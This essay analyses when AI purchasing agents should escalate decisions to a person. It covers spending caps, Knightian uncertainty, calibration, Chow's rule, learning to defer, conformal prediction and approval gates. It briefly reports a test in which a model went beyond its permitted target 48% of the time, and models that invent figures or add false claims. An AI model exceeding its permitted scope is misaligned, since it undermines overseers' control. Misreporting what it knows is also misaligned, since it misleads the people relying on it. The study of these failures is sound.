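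A spending cap applies only to purchases, so an agent with a $10,000 limit could still excuse a late delivery, terminate a contract or let a maintenance agreement renew. A cap on each order also doesn't limit total spending. Fifteen orders of $9,500 come to $142,500, and an agent under pressure to finish its work may learn that smaller orders go through faster. A monthly cap for each supplier would fix this second weakness.

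An internal cap may not protect the manufacturer from a supplier who does not know about it. The manufacturer should therefore write the cap into its contracts, along with a list of acts that take effect only if a named employee confirms them. The Model Law allows this, since UNCITRAL's guide recognises that a contract can require human involvement. A termination notice from the agent alone would then have no effect, and the supplier would know to ignore it.

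With these additions, agreed procedures could handle most of the table. Somebody with authority would still have to negotiate the procedures and choose the limits, and under the contract the listed acts go to a named employee, who needs enough time and information to refuse. Agreed procedures work best for events that the parties foresaw. When a supplier asks the manufacturer to excuse a delay after a fire at the supplier's factory, the contract may entitle the manufacturer to insist on payment, but a manager has to decide whether it should.

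## Risks that cannot be responsibly estimated

A manager deciding whether to excuse a late delivery can find the value of the delay in the contract, but nobody at the manufacturer can look up how likely the valves are to be late on the new shipping route. With $15,000 to gain from the order and $200,000 to lose from a delay, the order makes sense only if the chance of delay is below 7.5%.

### Risk, uncertainty and unknown severity

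In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot, which economists usually call Knightian uncertainty. Warehouse fires are a risk in Knight's sense. An insurer with records of thousands of warehouses knows roughly how many burn down each year, so an owner can pay a premium and treat fire as an ordinary cost. Knight described true uncertainty as "not susceptible to measurement and hence to elimination" by insurance, as quoted by FEE, an American economics foundation.

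Some statisticians reject the distinction because they treat a probability as a degree of belief, which anyone can state by saying what odds they would bet at. But one shipping expert might sincerely believe the chance of delay is 2% and another that it is 20%, and those estimates would lead to opposite decisions about the order. A probability is defensible if someone could show the people who would bear the loss why it is better than the alternatives, and neither expert could do that for the new route.

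The severity of a loss can be unknown even when its probability is well established. Suppose good records show that 1% of valves of a certain model leak. A water leak might ruin a $5,000 batch, while a solvent leak into a river could lead to cleanup costs, fines and lawsuits with no obvious upper limit. Calculating expected loss requires both probability and severity, so the agent cannot decide from the leak rate alone whether to buy the valve for a solvent line.

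### What a responsible estimate needs

Software can reasonably act on a risk estimate when four conditions hold:

- There are past cases that resemble the new one.
- The process that produced those cases is still working in the same way.
- The loss has a limit, for example because a contract caps it.
- Someone has checked the estimator's earlier predictions against what happened.

The new shipping route fails the first condition. A busy route through a strait where a war has just started has thousands of past cases but fails the second.

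### A thousand orders without a failure

Suppose a company has placed 1,000 similar orders without a failure, and a failure would cost €10 million. The failure rate could still be above zero. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember this when reading about operations with no reported complications. They recommended a formula known as the rule of three: after *n* cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*, provided *n* is above 30.

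The rule comes from asking how high the failure rate could be before a clean record became implausible. If each order fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

For 1,000 orders the limit is about 0.3%, so the expected loss per order could reach 0.003 × €10 million = €30,000.

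This is an upper bound, and an agent that treats it as a best guess can make bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) warn in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* that using such bounds to be conservative may backfire in later calculations. If the company earns €20,000 on each order, an agent that used the upper bound as its estimate would stop buying.

Winkler and colleagues prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the record with a prior, meaning what the company believed before it had any record. If the company considered every failure rate from 0% to 100% equally likely, its average estimate after 1,000 clean orders would be 1 in 1,002, or an expected loss of about €10,000. Another common "neutral" prior, the Jeffreys prior, gives about €5,000. At a profit of €20,000, the order is worthwhile under either prior, but at €7,000 it is worthwhile only under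 the Jeffreys prior. Winkler and colleagues advise being "candid" rather than conservative and building the prior from real knowledge, such as the failure rates of similar suppliers.

*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding upper limits together overstates the combined risk. Suppose production and shipping each have 1,000 cases without failure, so each has a 95% upper limit of about 0.3%. Adding the limits gives 0.6%, but if both true rates were 0.3%, the chance of seeing no failures in either would be 5% of 5%, or 0.25%. The 95% upper limit for the two rates combined is still about 0.3%.

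### Why the bound fails on a new route

The formula applies only if the next order is like the previous thousand. If those orders crossed the North Sea and the next one goes through the Arctic, the company has no relevant cases, so it cannot bound the failure rate below 100%. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance that one order in twenty is lost on the Arctic route. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 0.05 × €10 million = €50,000 to the expected loss, which is more than the supposed ceiling.

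A change in the market can cause the same problem even if the route stays the same. A supplier that never failed while demand was low may start rationing supplies in a shortage.

The orders may also be less independent than they look. If the thousand orders travelled on 40 ships, and a shipwreck would destroy everything on board, the company has only 40 independent cases. The limit is then about 7.5%, and the expected loss per order could reach €750,000.

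A record with no failures also contains no information about how bad a failure would be. The €10 million figure has to come from another source, perhaps a liability cap or an engineer's study of the plant. An agent that used the average price of earlier orders instead would be multiplying a carefully estimated probability by a guess.

### How to check an estimator

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 90% likely happen nine times in ten. Researchers measure this by grouping predictions by stated confidence and comparing each group with the outcomes. Suppose an agent gives itself a 90% chance of success on each of 60 tasks and succeeds at 45, then gives itself a 60% chance on each of another 40 and succeeds at 24. Its 60% estimate matches the results, but its 90% estimate is 15 points too high because it succeeded at only 75% of those tasks. Expected calibration error is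 the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, weighted by the number of cases in each group: 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 0 = 9 points.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting success as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. This agent scores 0.222. An agent that gave every task a 69% chance of success, the overall success rate, would score 0.214 and be perfectly calibrated, but its estimates would be useless for deciding which tasks to hand over. Researchers also measure discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher probability than a randomly chosen failure. A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

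### Whether language models know when they are likely to be wrong

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They then asked separate agents, each built on the same model that did the work, how likely the work was to succeed. Some saw only the task and the existing code, while others saw the finished work.

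| Model | Actual success | Predicted success after the work | Discrimination before the work | Discrimination after the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident, and none could reliably tell good work from bad. Seeing the finished work did not help them and may have made them slightly worse, although the differences were not statistically significant.

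Overconfidence has persisted in the much stronger models released since then. *Blind Spots* (October 2026) asked models to predict their success at computer tasks before starting. They overestimated it by 13 to 38 percentage points on one set of tasks and by 15 to 41 on a harder set. They lowered their predictions for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rate fell.

Another way to test self-knowledge is to see whether a model declines to answer when it doesn't know. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe a benchmark by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which originally had 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models answer without search tools, after an instruction to answer only if they are confident. The firm's "hallucination rate" is:

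incorrect answers / (incorrect + partially correct + unanswered)

The results for autumn 2026 vary widely. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's models did much better in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The September figures are not strictly comparable with the later ones because Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions from the benchmark in October.

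The rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model got wrong or declined, so a rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are wrong. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly, gets 236 wrong and declines the other 164. Its rate is 236/400, or 59%, but it gave a wrong answer to less than a quarter of the questions. The measure also misses lucky guesses, which count as correct.

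A low rate also doesn't mean that a model knows a lot. In 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16% of the questions correctly but had a rate of 26%, while GPT-5 answered 39% correctly and had a rate of 81%, so a company choosing an agent should look at both figures. The benchmark tests memory for facts, so a model that rarely guesses on it could still misjudge the chance that a shipment will be late.

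A model that declines to answer may still make false claims. *PhantomBench* (2026) asked models about things that do not exist and examined 64 responses in which they declined to answer. Eleven contained false information, usually in a remark about a related subject. A purchasing agent could similarly say that it has no data on a route, then invent a fact about the port.

### When an agent has misread its situation

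An agent estimates risk from what it believes is happening. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) defines good confidence as the probability that the whole task eventually succeeds, given the instructions, the agent's earlier actions and the responses it has received so far. If the agent has misunderstood this history, its estimate can be badly wrong even when it reasons carefully.

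Suppose the purchasing agent believes it is placing orders in a supplier's test system, where mistakes cost nothing. It puts the chance of a loss at 0.1%. If there is a 5% chance that the system is live, and a live order would cause a loss 30% of the time, the true figure is:

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 30% ≈ 1.6%

That is about sixteen times the agent's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility the agent omitted. Asking the agent to check its arithmetic would not help, since the arithmetic was correct.

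Plausible work can hide such a mistake. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' tasks, which involved a web browser's dark mode, an agent that had seen only the problem estimated a 45% chance of success and correctly named the main danger. Another agent, which had seen a tidy solution that turned out to fail, estimated 82%. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs brought its estimates closer to the truth, but for GPT-5.2-Codex this only lowered them all by about the same amount and did not make it better at spotting failures.

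Newer models may misjudge the limits of a task less often. In one test, OpenAI checked whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards it has in normal use, and GPT-6 Astra never did. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the later GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and still struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's judgement, but self-assessment is least trustworthy in a model that combines these traits. A better check is for the company to confirm basic facts outside the agent, such as whether the supplier's system is live.

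### The case for handing unknown risks to a person

The argument for involving a person can be put in four steps:

1. When no probability is defensible, the company's ordinary rule of comparing expected gains and losses gives no answer.
2. If the agent fills the gap with a number, that number decides how much danger the company accepts.
3. Accepting danger on behalf of a company, its workers or its customers requires authority, and someone should answer for it.
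4. Therefore an accountable person should decide whether to go ahead.

One objection is that the person cannot estimate the risk either, and AI may now be the better forecaster. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time on 5 September 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, statistically indistinguishable from a tie. A year earlier, they had led by about 20.

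This objection succeeds for some risks. If the manufacturer wants to know whether dockworkers will strike before March, a leading AI forecaster with a published record can probably predict this better than the purchasing manager. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, says that a model can do in half an hour research that would take him a week. Forecasts like these can turn some Knightian uncertainty into ordinary risk, and the agent can then use the estimated probability.

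But a good record applies only to similar questions and forecasters. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by about 12 points, so a company cannot assume that whichever bot it buys will perform like the top ten. Contest questions also have to be settled within months to be scored. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried an AI forecaster on a philanthropic project to end respiratory infections. A system will give a probability for such a question, but it may be years before anyone can check it. However accurate the forecast, the manufacturer must still decide how large a loss to accept. Telling the Future suggests that working out how to use forecasts may now be harder than making them accurate.

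Defenders of the argument can reply that a person can do more than estimate. The manager could first send ten small trial shipments. If 2% of deliveries are late, there is an 82% chance that all ten arrive on time, but if 20% are late, the chance is only 11%. Ten on-time arrivals would therefore be useful evidence, although by the rule of three it would take about 40 to bring the upper limit on the late rate down to 7.5%. A trial is also easier to undo than a full order. The manager could instead wait for other companies to use the route, but the quote might expire or the factory might run out of valves.

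Insurance is another possibility. If an insurer will cover the full $200,000 for $9,000, the order is worth $6,000 however often ships are late.

Most of this does not require a person. An agent can book trial shipments, ask for insurance quotes or wait, and it should do so before interrupting anyone, as long as these steps are cheap and within its authority. The reply is strongest when no more information is available and someone has to accept the remaining danger. The manager's guess about the delay may be no better than the agent's, but the company can authorize the manager to take the chance and ask afterwards why they took it.

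### Choosing without a probability

Suppose the manufacturer can also use an older route, which costs $6,000 more and delivers late 1% of the time. The table shows the average profit from each option under the two experts' beliefs about the new route.

| Option | If 2% of deliveries on the new route are late | If 20% are late |
|---|---|---|
| New route | $11,000 | −$25,000 |
| Older route | $7,000 | $7,000 |
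| No order | $0 | $0 |

An expected-value rule needs a probability for each column. If *q* is the chance that the pessimistic expert is right, the new route is worth $11,000 − $36,000*q* on average, which is more than $7,000 only when *q* is below one in nine. The manager still has to judge whether *q* is above or below one in nine, but does not need an exact figure.

A worst-case rule chooses the option whose worst result is least bad, so it doesn't need *q*. In the table, that option is the older route. But if the manufacturer applied the rule to each delivery, it would never order anything that might arrive late, because one late shipment on even the older route would leave it $191,000 worse off. Someone therefore has to decide which bad outcomes are serious enough to count.

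Precautionary rules can be weaker or stronger. Under a weak rule, lack of proof does not justify skipping affordable precautions against a loss that might be serious or irreversible. Here that favours the older route, which costs only $4,000 in lost profit if the new route turns out to be fine. A strong rule forbids the new route until someone shows that it is safe. This can be sensible for a chemical that might poison a river, but it gives no guidance when waiting is also dangerous, as it would be if the factory's existing valves were about to fail.

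Expected value works well for losses that a company can estimate and afford many times over, but badly when one loss could end the business. Suppose a company with €8 million in reserves earns €40,000 on each order and faces a 0.3% chance of losing €10 million. The expected loss is €30,000, so each order looks worthwhile. An agent that assessed each order separately would overlook the roughly 26% chance of at least one failure over 100 orders, and one failure would bankrupt the company.

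Which rule to use depends on how much the company can lose and who else would be hurt. For recurring orders, someone with authority can choose the rule in advance and let the agent apply it. The purchasing manager may be entitled to risk a $200,000 stoppage, but the directors should decide whether to risk a loss that could bankrupt the company. If a failed valve could burn workers, safety law also limits the risk that the manager or the directors may accept on the workers' behalf.

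## Rules for deciding when to hand over

Whoever decides how much risk the company accepts cannot review every order, so software has to apply that decision to each one. Engineers have worked on one part of this problem since the 1950s, namely how sure a machine should be before it acts on its own answer. Their rules handle possible mistakes well, but they need additions to cover tied options, legal duties and risks that nobody can estimate.

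### Chow's rule

Chow (1957) studied machines that recognise printed characters. Such a machine could name a character or reject it, and Chow assigned a cost to each kind of error, to rejection and to correct recognition. The rule that engineers now call Chow's rule compares the average cost of answering with the cost of rejecting. Let *p* be the probability that the machine's best answer is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, and *R* the cost of rejecting the case. The machine should reject when:

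(1 − *p*)*L* > *R*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *R*/*L*

If handing a case to a person is a fifth as bad as making an error, the machine should decide only when its answer has more than an 80% probability of being correct. This rule requires estimating only whether the probability is above or below 80%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether the probability is above 88% or above 96%.

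This version assumes that whoever receives the case always gets it right. If a human reviewer is wrong with probability *h*, handing over costs *R* + *hL* on average, and the rule becomes:

(1 − *p*)*L* > *R* + *hL*, or equivalently *p* < 1 − *h* − *R*/*L*

Suppose an agent checks whether a batch of valves meets a factory's technical specification. A wrong answer costs €50,000. An engineer can review the batch for €200 and is wrong 1% of the time. If the agent is 97% likely to be right, acting on its own answer costs an average of 0.03 × €50,000 = €1,500, while handing over costs an average of €200 + 0.01 × €50,000 = €700, so the agent should hand over. The two options cost the same when the agent is 98.6% likely to be right, since 0.014 × €50,000 = €700.

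*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives the same threshold for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. The threshold is slightly higher early in a task, because stopping the small model then saves computation.

The formula also gives the loss above which a review is worth its cost. With the same engineer and an agent that is right 97% of the time, a review lowers the chance of error by two percentage points, so it pays for itself only if the loss from an error exceeds €200 / 0.02 = €10,000. If the agent is right at least 99% of the time, a review is never worth its cost, however large the loss, because the engineer makes at least as many mistakes as the agent.

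The company must measure the engineer's error rate on the kind of case the agent hands over, which is often harder than average. If the engineer is wrong on 3% of these cases, a review costs €200 + €1,500 = €1,700, and the agent should decide the case itself. A company that measured its engineers on ordinary batches would hand over too many cases.

### When stated confidence is wrong

The rule also needs a good estimate of *p*. If the agent reports 99% but is right only 97% of the time, it keeps cases it should hand over and loses an average of €800 on each. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of answer. Shaikh concludes that improving a model's calibration matters more than building a cleverer handover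 rule.

Language models do not reliably apply a sensible threshold on their own. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in similar cases, and estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time. This threshold ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for two others, so those two would probably escalate most cases even if told that the rule was always right. Larger models were not consistently more or less cautious.

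When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, the model should have escalated if its chance of being right was below 75%. GPT-5-mini made the right choice 64.7% of the time, and 87.1% after the researchers stated the cost ratio and allowed it more reasoning. A smaller model that they trained to write out the calculation almost always chose correctly. When it wasn't given the accuracy figure, it made one up and chose correctly only about 84% of the time. These models are well behind the best ones of late 2026, but a company can avoid the problem with any model by calculating the threshold in ordinary code.

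The company can choose the threshold from a modest number of past cases if it allows for chance. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes a cheap AI judge that passes uncertain items to a stronger one. The paper accepts a threshold only with 95% confidence that the two judges together are at most two percentage points less accurate than the stronger judge alone. This test is strict with small samples. For example, if the combination adds one mistake in 100 cases and avoids none of the stronger judge's mistakes, the observed loss is one point, but the true loss could plausibly be 2.6 points, so the threshold fails.

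*LEASH* (2026), a system in which a weak agent can hand a computer task to a stronger one, instead fixes the share of tasks to hand over. It sets the uncertainty threshold from the most uncertain step in each task, because one step above the threshold triggers a handover. Flagging the most uncertain 5% of *steps* would hand over about 64% of 20-step tasks if the steps were independent. Fixing the share of tasks keeps the workload predictable but puts no limit on the errors in the tasks that the weak agent keeps.

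### Learning to defer

Chow's rule applies to a fixed model. Learning to defer usually means training the model and the referral rule together, so that training can focus on the cases the model will decide itself.

Suppose half of a company's orders are for standard parts and half are for custom parts. A model trained without a referral rule decides 95% of each type correctly. A second model, trained with a referral rule, decides 99% of standard orders and 80% of custom orders correctly, so it is less accurate overall if it handles every order itself. But if a buyer who is right 97% of the time handles all the custom orders, the buyer and the second model together decide 98% of all orders correctly. The same buyer and the first model would decide 96% correctly.

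According to *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), Mozannar and Sontag gave the method its modern form in 2020 by treating "defer" as one more answer that the model can choose. With *n* ordinary answers and several experts, the model has one extra output for each expert, as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) sets out. Consulting an expert costs a fee plus whatever loss the expert's own mistakes cause. If an error counts as 1 and the fee is *β*, the best policy for a case *x* is to defer when:

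P(expert is right | *x*) − *β* > P(model's best answer is right | *x*)

With the engineer's figures, *β* is 200/50,000 = 0.004, and the threshold is again 98.6%. But the expert's accuracy can now vary with the case, so the model might defer often on custom valves and rarely on standard ones.

The number of mistakes such a system makes changes in jumps, but standard training methods need a loss that changes smoothly. Developers therefore minimise a smooth substitute, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is *consistent* if getting close to its minimum also gets close to the best possible decisions. *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) reports that Mozannar and colleagues showed in 2023 that earlier consistent surrogates could still miss a simple model and referral rule that together made no errors. Surrogates published in 2025 avoid this failure and also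 work with several experts.

A company that rents its model from a vendor usually can't retrain it, but it can still use the two-stage version, which trains only the referral rule. Both versions require past cases with known right answers and a record of what the company's experts decided in them. The experts must also still perform as they did in those records. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) relaxes this requirement by letting a person's accuracy change with their workload.

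### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's single answer into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. An agent can act when the set contains one answer and hand over when it contains several. The method works as follows:

1. Take *n* past cases that the model did not train on and whose right answers are known.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right answer.
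3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the acceptable miss rate. Call it *q*.
4. For a new case, return every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 1 − *q*.

The set then contains the right answer with probability at least 1 − *α*. With 99 past deliveries and a miss rate of 10%, *q* is the 90th score. If that score is 0.7, the set includes every outcome with a probability of at least 30%. If the model's probabilities for a delivery are 62% on time, 35% late and 3% lost, the set is "on time or late", so the agent hands the decision over.

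The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, although a poor model will return large sets. It requires the new case and the past cases to be exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. Deliveries on a new shipping route, for example, do not meet this condition.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 orders are routine and 100 are unusual. If the sets contain the right answer for 846 routine orders and 54 unusual ones, coverage is 90% overall but only 54% for the unusual orders.

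It also does not limit errors among the cases the agent keeps. Suppose the agent hands over 600 of 1,000 cases because their sets contain several answers, and all 100 misses fall among the other 400. The agent is then wrong in a quarter of the cases it decides. A company should therefore measure accuracy separately for single-answer sets.

### When reviewers are busy

All these methods can produce more referrals than people can handle. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the condition for proper review as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* is the time each one needs, and *C* is the reviewers' available time. For example, 120 cases at ten minutes each need 20 hours of review, but the reviewers may have only 15. If 5% of those cases contain an error and hurried reviewers catch 60% of errors instead of 90%, the average number of missed errors rises from 0.6 to 2.4.

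One response is to make the threshold depend on the queue. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, show that the best policy hands over a case when the model's accuracy is below:

1 − *M*(*b*)/*c*

Here *c* is the cost of an error and *M*(*b*) is the cost of adding a case to a queue of *b* cases, including the delay to other cases. The model assumes experts are always right, but the same adjustment works with a fallible reviewer. If a queue adds €300 in delay costs to the engineer's review, the threshold falls from 98.6% to 98.0%.

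Saketos and colleagues also address missing feedback. The company learns whether the model was right only when an expert reviews the case, so a model that is overconfident on one type of case may stop sending those cases to experts and never be corrected. Their algorithm starts with pessimistic estimates of the model's accuracy and relaxes them as experts review more cases.

The algorithm was tested in simulations built from small language models' answers to mathematical and medical questions. A model's confidence was measured by how many of its 20 attempts at a question gave the same answer. On the medical questions, the larger of the two main models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 attempts agreed. A policy that trusted agreement as a measure of accuracy had 20 to 65 times the avoidable losses of the best version of the algorithm on those questions. On the mathematical questions,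 that policy was competitive.

When reviewers can see only some of the cases, the riskiest are not always the best ones to send. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should also depend on whether a reviewer can fix the problem, how much harm it would do and how long the review takes. In its test, when reviewers could check 20% of outputs, ranking by risk alone let almost as few wrong answers reach users as the paper's method did. The paper's method did better on another measure, but that advantage depended on assumptions about which types of error people can correct.

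### What a confidence rule cannot detect

Chow's formula gives the wrong result for a tie. If neither valve supplier is better, choosing either one is not a mistake, so the expected loss from choosing wrongly is zero. Because a review still costs money, the agent chooses a supplier instead of handing over the decision. Learning to defer has a related problem, because a tie has no right answer to train on. If developers use past purchases as the answers, the model learns the priorities of whoever made those purchases.

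A duty to have a person decide applies however accurate the model is. Suppose a lender's model is right 99.99% of the time, an error costs €50,000, and a review costs €700. The expected loss without review is only €5 per decision, but Article 22 of the GDPR still restricts automatic refusals.

The software should check a legal duty as a separate condition, because adding the expected fine to the loss may not be enough to prevent a violation. If the lender thinks it has a 0.1% chance of paying a €100,000 fine for each refusal, this adds only €100 to the loss, and breaking the law still has the lower expected loss.

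When nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can defend a value for *p* or *L* in the formula. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) offers some help by distinguishing ambiguity rejection from novelty rejection. Ambiguity rejection applies when the model cannot determine the right answer from the features it has, perhaps because similar past cases turned out differently. Novelty rejection applies when a case is too unlike the training data.

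A novelty check can run as a separate filter before the model, which makes the reason for a handover clear. But it can compare only the features it receives. If the shipping data include distance and carrier but not the route, a delivery through the Arctic may pass as an ordinary one.

### Two published rules for agents

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, gives a broader rule. An agent should escalate if any of these conditions holds:

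- its probability of success is below a confidence threshold
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions
- the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit

This is better than relying on confidence alone, because even a confident agent has to ask before it deletes a file. But Roitman's examples of irreversible actions include making purchases and sending emails, so an agent would need approval for every purchase and even for emailing a supplier to get a quote. The spending limit therefore adds nothing for purchases, although it could still apply to other costs such as computing.

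The fixed confidence threshold ignores how much is at stake. With a 95% threshold, an agent that is 90% sure about a reversible choice that could lose €100 would request a €200 review to avoid an expected loss of €10. The rule also doesn't check for tied options or for a duty to have a person decide. A lender's software could be confident in a loan refusal that is reversible and costs little, and so meet none of the conditions for handing over, even if a person were required to decide.

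The purchasing scenario in *Think Before You Act*, in which an agent escalates a $45,000 order, has a similar overlap. A workflow rule requires a person to approve orders above $10,000, but a global rule already requires explicit human confirmation of every irreversible action and names purchase orders as an example. Global rules take precedence, so even a $500 order needs confirmation. The $10,000 limit therefore matters only if "approval" requires something more than "confirmation", such as a more senior person.

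The simplest fix is to count a signed contract or standing policy as confirmation for small repeat orders. The company could then set the limit using its own error rates and review costs, as in the calculation that gave €10,000 for the valve batches.

In that system, a language model determines whether the rules apply, and its answer may vary between runs. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) separates "hard" controls, such as mandatory escalation of large payments, from "soft" ones that only add to a risk assessment. Ordinary code can enforce a hard control the same way every time.

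An approval gate can do more than allow or block an action. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six interventions: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. A gate could, for instance, narrow the agent's authority from placing any order to ordering only a trial shipment. Tallam also argues that gates need memory, since a series of permitted actions can add up to a forbidden one. An agent may be allowed to read one supplier's confidential prices and to email another supplier, but not to do both in the same negotiation.

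### A combined rule

A fuller rule puts legal gates before any calculation. For each decision, including a decision to let a deadline pass, the software makes four checks:

1. Legal gate: if the law forbids the action, stop. If the law, a contract or the company's own limits on authority require a person to decide, hand over to someone who has that authority. Continue if a person has already accepted this kind of commitment and the law allows the software to apply that decision.
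2. Unestimable risk: if similar past cases, a stable process, a limit on the loss or a checked forecaster is missing, work out a plausible range for the risk. Continue if the same option wins throughout the range. Otherwise look for a cheap way to remove the problem, such as insurance, and hand over if none exists.
3. Tie: rank the options at both ends of the permitted weights. Continue if the same option wins at both ends, if the choice is trivial, or if an adopted rule or lottery settles it. Otherwise hand over.
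4. Expected loss: hand over if (1 − *p*)*L* > *R* + *D* + *hL*, where *D* is the cost of delay. Otherwise act and keep a record.

The legal check comes first because it needs no probability estimate and applies regardless of how confident the software is or how long the queue is. The risk check must come before the tie check because a ranking means little if the figure for one option is invented. The expected-loss calculation comes last because its formula is reliable only after the software has completed the other three checks.

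The software should finish all four checks before it contacts anyone, unless the law forbids the action outright. Otherwise a manager might approve the contract in the morning and get a separate question about the shipping route in the afternoon. *Think Before You Act* includes the intended action, the rule that stopped it and the agent's reasoning in each escalation message. For a tie or an unknown risk, the message should also list the rejected options and the missing evidence.

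The table applies the rule to the valve order. Neither supplier has a signed contract with the manufacturer yet, and the valves are for a critical production line. We assume the agent is 99.5% accurate at matching valves to the specification, a mismatch costs $20,000 to fix, and a review costs $200 and has a 1% error rate.

| Check | First order | Repeat order a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Legal gate | A person must accept the new supplier's terms | The signed contract covers this price and quantity |
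| Unestimable risk | On the new route, a 2% to 20% chance of delay spans the 7.5% break-even point | The older route has records, with 1% of deliveries late |
| Tie | B wins if price counts for 0.4, and A wins if it counts for 0.6 | The manager has set the weight on price at 0.4, so B wins |
| Expected loss | $100 if the agent acts, $400 if a person reviews | The same |
| Result | The purchasing manager decides | The agent places the order |

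Before it sends the first order to the manager, the agent looks for ways to avoid the unknown risk. Insurance and the older route both replace that risk with known figures, so the manager can choose between measurable options. Suppose the manager chooses supplier B and the older route, signs the contract, and records that price has a weight of 0.4 on critical lines.

A confidence rule would have let the agent place the first order without review, because a review costs more than it saves. Roitman's rule would have stopped both orders because both are purchases. The combined rule stops only the order that raises an open question. If a later order exceeds the contract's quantities, the agent has to ask again.

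### False alarms and missed cases

Any set of checks will flag some cases that don't need a person and miss some that do. Suppose an agent handles 2,000 orders a week and 40 of them need a person. If the checks catch 90% of the 40 and wrongly flag 5% of the rest, the manager receives 36 real cases and 98 false alarms. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes more than 13 hours a week, with nearly three-quarters of that time spent on false alarms.

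Stricter settings might catch 80% of the real cases and wrongly flag only 1% of the others. The manager would then spend about five hours a week on 52 cases, but the checks would miss eight real cases a week instead of four. Missing a tie between two similar mugs does no harm, but missing a case the legal gate should have caught could make a decision unlawful. The company should therefore accept more false alarms from the legal gate and fewer from the tie check.

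Missed cases are hard to find because nobody looks at them. With the looser settings, the agent decides 1,866 orders a week alone, and four of them should have gone to a person. Reviewing a random sample of 50 each week would turn up one of these about every nine weeks. The company would learn faster by also reviewing orders that barely passed a check and by feeding the system invented orders that it should stop.

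It helps to record why each handover happened. In *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), an agent that declines to decide gives a category of reason, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. Frequent handovers for insufficient evidence may mean that the agent needs another data source. If most handovers concern the same two priorities, the manager can adopt a rule for choosing between them.

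### When nobody replies

The design must also cover cases where the manager is ill or ignores the message. CHAP lets an agent ask a question with fixed options and a default that applies if nobody answers in time. In its example, a customer with two active orders mentions cancelling only one, and a support agent asks a colleague what to do.

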